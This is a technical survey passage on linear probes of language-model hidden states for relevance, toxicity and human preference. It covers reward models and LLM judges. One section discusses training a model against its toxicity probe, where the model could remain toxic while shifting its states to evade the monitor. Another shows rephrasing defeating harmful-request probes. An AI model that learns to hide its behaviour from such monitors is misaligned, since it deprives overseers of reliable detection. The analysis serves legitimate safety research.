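Relevance becomes readable at different depths even in models that do the same job. Vast and colleagues applied each cross-encoder's own scoring head to the summary token at every layer. Relevant and irrelevant documents received similar scores up to layer 7 in MiniLM, which has 12 layers, and up to layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, which has 24. But in MonoBERT-base, which has 12 layers like MiniLM, the scores began to diverge around layer 3. Each head was trained only on the last layer's states, so some of the late divergence may occur because the head fits earlier layers poorly.

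A second analysis avoided this problem by fitting a linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis) at each layer. In MiniLM, accuracy rose steadily with depth at the query's tokens, the document's tokens and the summary token. In both MonoBERT models, it did so only at the summary token. These accuracies are probably too high, because Vast and colleagues used only pairs that the cross-encoder had classified correctly. They also left DeBERTa-v3, on which OpenAssistant's reward model is built, to future work.

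*Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) describes a way to measure relevance by layer without training a probe. The method ranks search results using only the attention within one layer, calibrated against a null input. The equivalent for a reward model would be to measure attention from the reply's tokens to the prompt's, calibrated against a blank prompt. This would avoid the risk that a probe learns a shortcut from its training labels, but attention can also be high just because the reply repeats words from the prompt.

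### How to make off-topic replies

Most preference datasets don't label whether a reply is on topic, so the experimenter has to create the off-topic examples. The easiest way is to shuffle the replies, so that each appears once with its own prompt and once with a different one. Neither the reply alone nor the prompt alone then predicts the label. The experimenter should shuffle separately within the training and test sets. Otherwise a reply could be on topic in training and off topic in the test, and a probe that had memorised it would score below chance.

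Randomly swapped replies are usually easy to spot because they share few words with the prompt, may be in another language, and often have the wrong format or length, such as a block of code after a request for a poem.

Swapping replies between prompts on the same subject removes much of this. A probe can still use names, numbers and rare words from the prompt to identify the original reply, and some swapped replies will fit their new prompt, since two people may have asked for nearly the same recipe. The usual counterpart in search is to use irrelevant documents that BM25 ranks highly, called hard negatives. But if the hard negatives repeat more of the query than the relevant documents do, high overlap becomes a clue that a document is irrelevant. It is safer to choose examples so that overlap has a similar distribution in both classes.

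Vast and colleagues found that their linear classifiers separated relevant documents from random negatives more easily than from hard negatives, and that the characteristic rise in accuracy came at a later layer with hard negatives. Two heads in MonoBERT-large stood out when the negatives were random but not when they were hard. A claim that relevance becomes detectable at layer 10, for example, therefore means little without a description of the off-topic examples.

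The hardest examples are replies on the right subject that miss the task. Someone asks for a lasagne recipe without cheese and gets an ordinary one, or asks for a translation of a question and gets an answer to it. LLMBar contains pairs of this kind. If a person or a language model writes the faulty replies on purpose, they may differ from the good ones in style, length or general quality, and a probe can use those differences without using the prompt. A balanced design prevents this here too. The experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one requirement, such as lasagne with and without cheese, gets a good reply to each, and pairs each reply with both prompts, so that it is right for one and wrong for the other.

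| Source of the off-topic reply | Shortcuts that can remain | Baselines that expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompt, chosen at random | Shared words, broad subject, language, format, length | Word overlap, sentence-embedding similarity, a classifier using only length and format |
| Another prompt on the same subject | Names, numbers and rare words from the prompt | Word overlap with extra weight on rare words, such as BM25 |
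| Specially written to miss the task | Style, length, quality of writing | A probe on the reply without its prompt |

The word-overlap baseline can be a logistic regression on one number, the share of the prompt's words that recur in the reply. For the embedding baseline, a separate model turns the prompt and the reply into one vector each, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

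These baselines can be high. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tried to detect user requests outside the scope a developer had set for a chatbot, such as a request for Python code to a healthcare policy bot. They had GPT-4o write chatbot instructions and both on-topic and off-topic requests. On about 17,000 test pairs, cosine similarity between ready-made embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.89 with no training on the task. A reward model probe that reached 0.89 on equally easy pairs would do no better than a general comparison of subject matter.

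Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned two classifiers, and both reached 0.99. One of them, a cross-encoder, had scored only 0.73 before fine-tuning, so much of its performance came from the new training. These results are therefore not evidence about frozen states. The classifiers may also have learned more than whether a request was on topic, because GPT-4o wrote both the on-topic and off-topic requests, and Chua and colleagues list style artefacts in synthetic data among the limits of their method.

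Their test on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, gives another reason for doubt. The researchers paired its requests with random chatbot instructions, and the better of their two classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.92. If they paired the harmless requests in the same way, nearly all of those were off topic too, and a classifier that detected only whether a request was on topic should have scored close to 0.5. The classifier may have been responding partly to harmfulness. An on-topic probe in a reward model could make the same mistake if toxic replies were more common in one class than in the other.

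### The missing evidence from reward models

None of these experiments measured fit in a reward model. They used search models, general chat models, or a classifier trained for the purpose. ArmoRM's linear ratings presumably depend on fit to some extent, but they come only from the last layer and don't isolate it.

RankLlama is the closest in design, but it was trained on both relevant and irrelevant documents, which directly encourages a model to represent relevance. A reward model is trained mostly on pairs of replies written for the same prompt. When both replies are on topic, comparing them doesn't train the model to distinguish on-topic from off-topic replies. It may still do so, because it started as a language model that had to use earlier text to predict later text. The results from search suggest that a probe on a reward model would detect randomly swapped replies without much difficulty.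 They give much less reason to expect success when both replies are lasagne recipes and only one leaves out the cheese.

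## Can a probe tell whether a text is toxic, and from which layer?

A toxicity probe could work in the first few layers, because a text can be abusive without any prompt, and sometimes because of a single word. Such probes often do work there in general language models, which most studies have used. It is harder to establish whether a probe detects abuse or only rude words, because both kinds of detector can score about the same on ordinary test data.

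### From one layer to all of them

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Lee and colleagues, describes an early toxicity probe that used only the last layer. They averaged that layer's states over all tokens and fitted a linear probe to Jigsaw, a dataset of 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They were mainly interested in the probe's weight vector, which they used as a toxic direction. A model's MLP blocks contain many fixed vectors that can be added to the running sum, and the researchers looked for the ones that contribute to this direction. When active, these vectors make toxic words more likely in the output. The researchers then mapped the main directions among these vectors to words in the vocabulary. One direction gave words such as "sexually", "intercourse" and "nude", none of which is abusive in itself. The texts a probe classifies as toxic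 depend on the comments and labels used to train it.

Finding how early the information is available requires probing layers before the last. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, examined layers throughout more than 20 models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. They scored both the models' inputs and their outputs for six attributes of toxicity, including threat. States at the input's tokens can be used to predict the toxicity of either the input or the output, and so can states at the output's tokens.

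The models strongly encoded the toxicity of both the input and the output that followed, particularly in lower layers. The second result may follow from the first, because if toxic prompts tend to get toxic continuations, a probe that detects only the prompt's toxicity will also predict the output's. To show that the input states contain further information about the output's toxicity, a probe would have to predict it better than the input's toxicity score alone does.

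The pairings that use output states also apply to a reward model, even though it doesn't generate text, because a decoder's states for a reply are the same whether it generated the reply or received it as text. A researcher can therefore probe the reply's tokens for the toxicity of either the reply or the prompt. However, if hostile prompts mostly come with hostile replies in the training data, a probe meant to detect toxic replies may rely on traces of the prompt instead. The training and test sets should therefore include hostile prompts with both polite and abusive replies.

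Waldis and colleagues also found that behavior and internal states vary between attributes, such as threat. This is plausible because profanity is largely a matter of vocabulary, while "I know which school your daughter goes to" can be a threat without containing an offensive word. A single accuracy curve for "toxicity" mostly describes whichever attribute is most common in the dataset, so it is better to plot each attribute separately.

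Models that encoded the input's toxicity more strongly generated less toxic output. This is plausible because a network can respond differently to abuse only if its states distinguish abuse from other text. The correlation alone doesn't show that stronger encoding reduces toxic output, since better training might improve both, but Waldis and colleagues also report causal evidence.

*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) describes a way to rank layers by toxicity without a probe. The method averages each layer's activations over toxic texts and over non-toxic texts, subtracts one average from the other and aggregates the absolute differences across neurons. This ranking can differ from a ranking by probe accuracy because it ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Suppose a neuron in an early layer has averages that differ by 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class,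 while a neuron in a late layer has averages that differ by 1 and a standard deviation of 10. The late neuron has the larger difference, but if the values are normally distributed, it separates the classes with an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.92 for the early neuron.

### Why early layers can be enough

A probe on the mean of all token vectors can detect an expletive from the input embeddings alone. A probe on the last token can detect an earlier expletive only after attention has moved information about it to that position, which may take just a layer or two.

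Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced what raises a toxicity probe's score. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on two small decoders, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using the last token's state at each layer. The toxicity data were 5,000 toxic and 5,000 detoxified sentences from ParaDetox, which pairs the two. The probe's direction was the difference between the two class averages, adjusted for the spread within the classes when they measured accuracy. Toxicity was linearly decodable from early layers in both models. Accuracy was 90.0% at layer 22 in Gemma and 90.9% at layer 14 in Llama.

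Palit and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder to find what causes the probe's score. This is a separately trained network that reproduces the blocks' output as a sum of "features", few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognizable kind of text. The researchers traced these features' influence through the network to the probe's score. They then used a penalised linear regression on 100 prompts to test whether a list of the features active in a prompt was enough to predict how far the prompt fell from the probe's threshold.

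For toxicity in Gemma, the list predicted the margin well, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual margins that was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. Two features from the first layer dominated the prediction, one responding to insults about a person's mental capacity and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half of the prompts. When either was active, the predicted margin moved by more than 17 points, and without them its sign flipped.

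The sentiment and reasoning probes had no such switch. For sentiment, the feature list explained at most 23% of the variance in the margin, and only 8% at layer 21, where the probe worked best. For reasoning, it explained at most 14%. Whether a film review is favorable often depends on negation or metaphor, which a list of active features captures poorly.

This is good evidence that the Gemma probe depended heavily on a few early features, but the labels of those features are less certain. The feature described as responding to expletives and slurs was also active in 87 of 100 sentiment prompts, at almost the same strength in favorable and unfavorable film reviews. Few film reviews contain slurs, so the label must leave out part of what activates the feature. The word-feature result also comes only from Gemma.

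A probe trained on ParaDetox pairs would probably learn to detect rude words, even if the model also represented intent. People usually detoxify a sentence by deleting or replacing its rude words, so those words are the most dependable difference between the two classes. Palit and colleagues argue that because both versions of a sentence share a topic, the probe cannot use topical keywords and has to isolate the intent to harm. The pairing does remove the topic as a clue, but the probe can still use the rude words.

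Palit and colleagues chose the late layers quoted above because, among layers with near-peak accuracy, these had the steepest rise in the toxic sentences' average score. That score grows when the hidden states get larger, even if the two classes are no easier to tell apart, so the choice of late layers doesn't show that toxicity becomes readable late. In Gemma, the score may rise fastest at layer 22, but a probe could already detect toxicity many layers earlier.

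A detector can score well on some toxicity datasets just by matching words. Suppose that 85% of the toxic comments in a dataset contain a word from some list, and so do 5% of the harmless ones. A detector that only checks the list has an AUROC of 0.90. In a second dataset, most of the abuse is implied, and only 20% of the toxic posts contain a listed word. If the rate among harmless posts is still 5%, the detector's AUROC falls to 0.575. A probe could therefore score well on the first dataset without having learned anything beyond the list.

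### Abuse without the words, and words without the abuse

Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tested something close to a linear probe on implied hate. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT-base and OPT-125M, on one hate speech dataset, then used the last layer's states to classify posts from another. For each class in the second dataset, they averaged the states of 500 training posts, and they assigned each test post to the class with the more similar average. This amounts to a linear probe along the difference between the two averages, after both are scaled to the same length. Unlike frozen pretrained models, these models had already been trained to detect hate.

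One test set was the Implicit Hate Corpus, whose hateful posts express hostility through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation. The probe was 75.5% accurate with BERT fine-tuned on that corpus. With BERT fine-tuned on HateXplain, a set of explicitly hateful posts, it was 63.6% accurate, although the class averages still came from the implicit corpus. That is slightly below the 65% or so that a classifier would get by always answering "not hateful", since only about 35% of the posts are hateful. The probe still found some signal, because its F1 averaged over the two classes was 61.5, compared with about 39 for that constant answer.

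Incitement was the hardest category. Models fine-tuned on other datasets classified only 40% to 58% of these posts correctly, roughly chance level. BERT repeatedly misclassified the post "White Alabama is counting on you," which uses only ordinary words and leaves the reader to infer the hostility.

Linear probes can still detect implied abuse, however. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested models that turn a whole text into one vector. A linear probe on the unmodified vectors of one such model, NV-Embed, beat a fine-tuned E5 model by about 3 points of F1 on the ToxiGen dataset, roughly matched it on the Implicit Hate Corpus, and did worse on two other datasets. Fine-tuning NV-Embed added only 2 points on ToxiGen. Frozen states can therefore hold a good deal of linearly decodable information about implied abuse, at least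 when the probe trains on examples of it. The weak results in *HatePrototypes* may be due more to its use of small models tuned for explicit hate than to the limits of linear probes.

Proskurina and colleagues report that stopping the computation at an intermediate layer works for both explicit and implied hate, although they expected implied hate to become readable at a deeper layer. Their fine-tuning may have moved the information into earlier layers, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the two kinds differ in depth in a frozen model. The embedding results don't settle this either, because they use only each model's final vector.

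A probe can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked for this error in probes that detect harmful requests rather than toxic language. The probes used the last token's state at the last layer of several chat models. On held-out examples from the training datasets, their accuracy was above 98%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100%, usually above 95%. On unfamiliar datasets, the probes' accuracy often fell sharply. One Llama 3.1 8B probe with 99.5% accuracy on familiar data detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench.

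The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about bread. A Llama probe trained on AdvBench classified only 20.6% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, this rose to 96.0%. The probe apparently relied mainly on phrasing, since it still classified most requests as harmful after the harmful part was replaced. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe could separate them by style.

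The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set with questions such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. They may be right, but many of these questions also have the short "how to" form that had misled the probes before. Separating the two explanations would require harmless questions in that form without alarming words. A toxicity probe is less likely to have this problem if its toxic and non-toxic texts come from the same source, as they do in Civil Comments and ParaDetox. Developers still find harmful-content probes attractive because they take so little compute to run.

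Quoted abuse would be a better test of whether a toxicity probe responds to more than individual words. Palit and colleagues open their paper with a harassment report that neutrally quotes a toxic message, but they don't measure how their probe scores such reports. No layer-by-layer test appears to have been published on quoted slurs, slurs that a group has reclaimed, or dialect. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which complete hate speech classifiers kept making mistakes on negation, euphemism and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate and may repeat it).

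A suitable test would keep the words fixed and change who is being abusive. For example, "I said you are an idiot and they disagree" and "They said you are an idiot and I disagree" contain the same words, apart from a capital letter, but the writer endorses the insult only in the first. In a model that adds no position information to its starting vectors, the average of those vectors is nearly the same for both sentences, so a probe on that average cannot separate them reliably. If accuracy on many such pairs, with wording not seen in training, rises at a later layer, the network must have used word order. This would measure the depth at which a probe can detect toxicity in context, which may be quite different from the depth at which it can detect rude words.

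Reclaimed slurs are harder to test this way, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. If the text doesn't identify the speaker, no probe can distinguish the two uses. Annotators may also wrongly label ordinary expressions from a dialect as toxic, in which case a probe that learns their mistake will get a higher test score than one that doesn't. To detect this, an experimenter needs labels from people who speak the dialect and a separate false-positive rate for harmless texts written in it.

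### Training a model against its toxicity probe

If a probe can recognize toxicity in a model's states, a developer might use it to train the model to be less toxic. But the model could stay just as toxic and only change its states so that the probe no longer detects it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this kind of training on a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training.

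Wehner and Fritz trained probes to predict whether the model's own replies were toxic. The model answered toxic comments from Civil Comments, and a separate RoBERTa classifier labeled each answer as toxic or not. They averaged the hidden states over only the answer's tokens, standardised the averages, and fitted a penalised logistic regression to 500 examples at each layer. Layer 20 did best on validation data. They describe the model as having 34 layers, but that is the depth of the 4B version of Gemma 3, and the 1B version has 26. Layer 20 is 59% of the way through a 34-layer model and 77% of the way through a 26-layer one, so the relative depth of the best layer is unclear.

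The first training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five replies. The one with the lowest toxicity score became the chosen reply, and the one with the highest became the rejected one. The score came from one probe, the average of ten probes, or the RoBERTa classifier.

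The second method was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments with the probe as a penalty. The loss was

L = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h),

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, p_probe(h) is the probability of toxicity that the frozen probe assigns to the average state h, and λ was 1. Here the training signal passes through the probe, so the model can directly learn states that lower the probe's output.

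Wehner and Fritz then measured AUROC with the probes used in training, with probes fitted before training but not used in it, and with probes refitted to the trained model's states.

| Training method | Toxic replies afterwards | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
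| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of the replies were toxic. DPO with probes reduced this share substantially. Fine-tuning on toxic comments increased it, and the penalty limited that increase only slightly. Toxicity was only slightly harder to detect when a probe supplied the training signal. The lowest AUROC for a probe used in training was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without the penalty.

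Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting restores detection. Their fine-tuning results support this, since the refitted probe reached 0.973 after training against one probe, but their DPO results do not. The refitted probes did slightly or clearly worse than the held-out ones in all three DPO runs, dropping to 0.770 after training with the text classifier. A less toxic model also produces fewer toxic replies for a new probe to learn from.

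A probe can also stop flagging toxic text while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose toxic replies score 0.7 and harmless ones 0.3, with the threshold at 0.5. If training lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.1, the ranking is still perfect, but the probe flags nothing. Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their experiment, and that a lower threshold recovers much of the lost accuracy.

Most surprisingly, DPO with probes preserved detection better than DPO with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices creates pressure to preserve the features the probe detects. This explanation is doubtful because the probe only selects the chosen and rejected texts, and the DPO loss depends only on their probabilities. A simpler possible explanation is that the text classifier also supplied the labels for measuring AUROC. The replies still labeled toxic after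 training against that classifier may have been mostly borderline cases, which would be hard for any probe to separate.

Chance is another possible explanation, since each condition ran with only one random seed and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. If the AUROCs come from the same prompts, the text-classifier run had only 11 toxic replies, and its held-out AUROC of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07.

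The probes' weight vectors are another reason not to speak of one toxicity direction in the model. Ten probes fitted to different sets of 500 examples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. The differences must come from the samples, because penalised logistic regression does not have the different local minima that Wehner and Fritz suggest as one cause. With so few examples for so many weights, quite different directions can separate toxic from harmless replies about equally well.

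## Can a probe tell which of two replies people preferred?

A probe can usually do better than chance, but how much better depends mostly on the dataset. Linear probes pick the preferred reply in more than three quarters of pairs on some datasets and in barely more than half on others. Preference, unlike toxicity, is defined only by what people choose, so a probe's accuracy depends on how much the two replies differ and how consistently people chose between them, as well as on the model.

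### The same models on three datasets

Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on 500 labeled pairs at a time. The table gives the percentage of validation pairs that the probes ranked correctly, first for the pretrained model and then for the version with preference training.

| Model | Nectar | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.7 → 79.4 | 62.6 → 62.8 | 58.2 → 57.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.0 → 80.4 | 60.2 → 62.3 | 61.5 → 61.0 |
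| Qwen 3 0.6B | 75.3 → 76.3 | 62.1 → 60.0 | 57.7 → 59.4 |

Accuracy varies by up to 21.7 points between datasets, while preference training changes it by at most 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. Much of what a probe uses is therefore already present in a model never trained on preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif also checked whether the models had memorised the labels during pretraining. A probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reached 78.3%.

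Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. For Qwen on Nectar, it rose steeply through the early layers, peaked around layer 15 of 28, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Nectar may be easier partly because its pairs come from a ranking of seven replies and can be far apart in quality. Another likely reason is that GPT-4 supplied the labels, and other strong language models may judge replies similarly. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen 3 14B which reply was better, it matched the label in 89.9% of pairs on Nectar and 71.2% on UltraFeedback, but in only 47.2% on HH-RLHF, where people made the choices. The probes' 75–80% on Nectar is therefore well below what is attainable. By contrast, the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, answered at chance on all three datasets, although a probe on its hidden states reached 75% on Nectar.

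Galatolo and Beloucif also report a very large gap between the average states of chosen and rejected replies, with a Cohen's d of 2.63 to 3.75. (Cohen's d is the distance between two averages in units of the spread within each group.) For a single normally distributed score, a d of 2.63 would be enough to rank 97% of randomly matched pairs correctly, but the probes were far less accurate. Held-out accuracy is the better guide to whether a probe can identify the preferred reply. Cohen's d was calculated here over a whole hidden state, so it presumably adds up small differences in thousands of numbers, some of which are sampling noise.

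The probes may also be using length. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, their mistakes were concentrated in pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these pairs are the most subjective, but probes that relied on length would also make more mistakes on them, because the two replies differ little in length.

### Does annotator agreement cap the score?

Accuracy of about 60% on HH-RLHF looks poor, but Galatolo and Beloucif argue that it is close to the limit because annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of pairs. They give no source for that figure, and a predictor can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree. Two annotators disagree when either one alone makes an unusual choice, whereas a predictor that always picks the more common choice is marked wrong only when the one annotator it is compared with makes an unusual choice.

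Suppose that each pair has a true preferred reply, and that each annotator picks it independently with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63,

which gives p ≈ 0.755. A predictor that always knew the true preference would match a single annotator's label 75.5% of the time, not 63%.

This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If they aren't, the limit is lower. In the extreme case, everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and the other 74% are coin tosses. Agreement is then 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63, and the best possible accuracy is also 63%, because no probe can predict a coin toss better than chance. With 63% agreement, the limit can therefore be anywhere from 63% to 75.5%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the pairs.

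Results from fully trained reward models help narrow this range. OpenAssistant's encoder scores 69.25% on HH-RLHF. The ten models that Oprea and Bâra trained on the dataset's text ranked 60% to 72% of pairs correctly, and the OpenAssistant encoder was again the best. If the 63% figure applies to the same labels, the extreme case can't be right, and the limit is at least about 72%. Frozen probes would then be about ten points below that limit.

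The small number of labels could explain the difference, since 500 is very few for a probe with thousands of weights. But Kirin's corrected result on HH-RLHF, with 32,000 training pairs and a different model, was only 61.5%. Training the whole network, or at least small additions throughout it, seems to provide something that a linear probe on frozen states does not.

Agreement figures also depend on how one counts. MT-Bench is a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports 64.6% human agreement on it, while *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 80%, probably because they treat ties differently. By the formula above, 64.6% agreement allows an accuracy of up to 77.0%, and 80% allows up to 88.7%. Mukherjee and Sitaram's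 probe reached 75.6% on MT-Bench, above their own agreement figure. They point out that agreement estimates the noise in the labels and doesn't bound accuracy.

### From 500 labels to 50,000

A weak probe can still be useful if labels are expensive. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 HH-RLHF pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained language models on the result. With DPO, these models beat models trained on only the original 500 pairs in four of five cases, as judged by a language model comparing their replies. They lost to models trained on all 50,000 original labels, winning or tying only 33% to 39% of comparisons. They matched models trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

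A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a fraction *a* of the labels is correct and the errors are random, the correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, and *n* noisy labels are about as useful as *n*(2*a* − 1)² clean ones. At the accuracies in the table for HH-RLHF, 57.7% to 61.5%, 50,000 probe labels are about as useful as 1,200 to 2,600 original ones. But a probe's errors are not random. If it scores longer replies higher, for example, the new model will learn to write longer replies.

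Galatolo and Beloucif's strongest results came from IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting. On HH-RLHF, for all five models, IPO models trained on probe labels won or tied more than half of their comparisons with models trained on the original labels. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, however, IPO models trained on probe labels lost more comparisons than they won against models trained on *random* labels in all ten cases. With Qwen 3 14B on Nectar, they lost 85%. If random labels can win, these comparisons don't measure label quality, so the HH-RLHF result doesn't show that probe labels are nearly as good as human ones. The DPO results are more informative.

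The method is meant for groups whose preferences differ from those in the standard datasets. Galatolo and Beloucif studied such preferences using PRISM, which records each annotator's background, and grouped its conversations by location and age. The average states of chosen and rejected replies were distinct in pretrained models, but much closer together or no longer distinct in the released chat versions. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences that differ from those used in training.

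The evidence for this is weaker than the word "erases" implies, because the distance between two averages doesn't determine a probe's accuracy. If preference training halves both the distance and the spread within each group, a probe works as well as before. On the standard datasets, preference training increased the distance by up to 40% while accuracy hardly changed. Testing the claim would require comparing probe accuracy on PRISM before and after alignment, but Galatolo and Beloucif report only the distances for that comparison. There may also be little to erase, since no method exceeded 57% on PRISM in *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark that compares probes with reward models and other evaluators.

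### When the model sees both replies

A reward model processes one reply at a time, so no single hidden state can contain the result of comparing two replies. Many other experiments use an LLM judge, a chat model that gets both replies in one prompt and is prompted to choose the better one. Attention can then compare the replies directly, and a single hidden state can contain the result. Findings from judges are therefore an imperfect guide to reward models.

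Maiya and colleagues used such judges to build a probe from an unfinished sentence. After showing the model both replies, they added a statement that the better one is Choice 1, and in a separate run that it is Choice 2. They took the hidden state at the final token in each run, which gave h₁ and h₂, and subtracted the average state for that ending, μ₁ or μ₂. The probability that Choice 1 is better is then

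σ(w·((h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂))).

The two inputs differ only in their last token, "1" or "2". Subtracting the averages removes the general difference between these tokens, and what remains should reflect which statement fits the replies better.

They found w in two ways: by logistic regression on human labels, and by taking, without labels, the direction in which the differences varied most (their first principal component). Both reached an F1 of roughly 0.8 on MT-Bench and beat the judges' own answers. The second method's success is more interesting because it uses labels only to decide which end of the direction means "better", so it can't learn a shortcut from them. However, the judge may have its own bias toward longer replies, which the direction would then include.

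Across six other datasets on text quality and common sense, the method without labels beat prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Logistic regression with 5,000 labeled examples did better still. It also beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same number of examples, though Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better when labels are plentiful.

A judge's verdict can also depend on which reply comes first, a problem that reward models avoid. In all four judges tested in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), linear probes on the states just before the verdict predicted which verdicts would change if the replies were swapped. A preference probe should therefore use both orders.

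Mukherjee and Sitaram did this on a much larger scale, with 50 judges and eight benchmarks. They averaged each judge's verdict over both orders and fitted a cross-validated logistic regression to that judge's hidden states, compressed to 48 dimensions. The table shows average accuracy over the 50 judges. The "length only" column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two replies, which they call the surface-confound score.

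| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

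The gap was largest on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse reply is made to look better. The probe was 84.6% accurate there, while the judges' verdicts were below chance. On HH-RLHF, the probe was less accurate than the averaged verdict and only slightly more accurate than a verdict from a single order of the replies.

The probe may have learned to rely on length, since it was trained on labels and always choosing the shorter reply is right 79.9% of the time on LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore used linear regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probe. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe reached 68.4%, against 48.2% for the verdict. About half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore remains. Some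 of that may still come from style, because a linear regression on nine features can't remove every stylistic cue. It can also remove real content that correlates with length.

The better reply in each LLMBar pair is the one that follows the instruction, so a probe that still works there is partly detecting whether a reply does what the prompt asked, not preference in general. This is the hard version of the on-topic signal, and the result is some evidence that frozen states contain it, at least when a judge can compare two replies side by side.

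### What the surface-confound score predicts

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose using the surface-confound score to decide in advance whether a probe is worth using. Across the eight benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain over the raw verdict. They calculated this gain with a simpler probe, which receives one number per layer, the verdict the judge would give if it stopped at that layer. As a rule of thumb, they recommend a probe when length alone predicts at least 75% of the labels.

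The correlation is real, but it doesn't show that the probe recovers an assessment of the replies missing from the judge's verdict. If a probe learned only length, its gain would be the length-only accuracy minus the verdict's accuracy, and on Mukherjee and Sitaram's figures that difference has a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the score. Such a probe would therefore produce nearly the same correlation as one that recovered good judgment. The controls for surface features are better evidence, and on RewardBench 2 little signal remains once they are applied. The nine features alone predict 98.0% of the labels there, and after their removal a probe was only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels.

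The probes' failure to transfer between benchmarks supports the same conclusion. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2. If that loss is measured against the verdict's accuracy, the probe scored well below 50%, so it chose the wrong reply more often than the right one. This could happen if the probe had learned a rule such as "shorter is better" and the preferred reply in RewardBench 2 tends to be the longer one. Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained probes on seven benchmarks and tested each on the eighth, and the probe beat the verdict in only one of the eight tests.

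Probes transferred better between judges. When applied to a new judge without labels for that judge, a probe fitted to other judges beat the new judge's own verdict by about 8 points on LLMBar but did slightly worse than the verdict on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

Probe labels can also be useful for training, despite the doubts about length. Mukherjee and Sitaram used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on LLMBar pairs. The model scored 46.3% on held-out pairs when trained on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on labels from a probe on the same judge, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and a model that had learned to prefer the shorter reply would score about as well as the one trained on probe labels.

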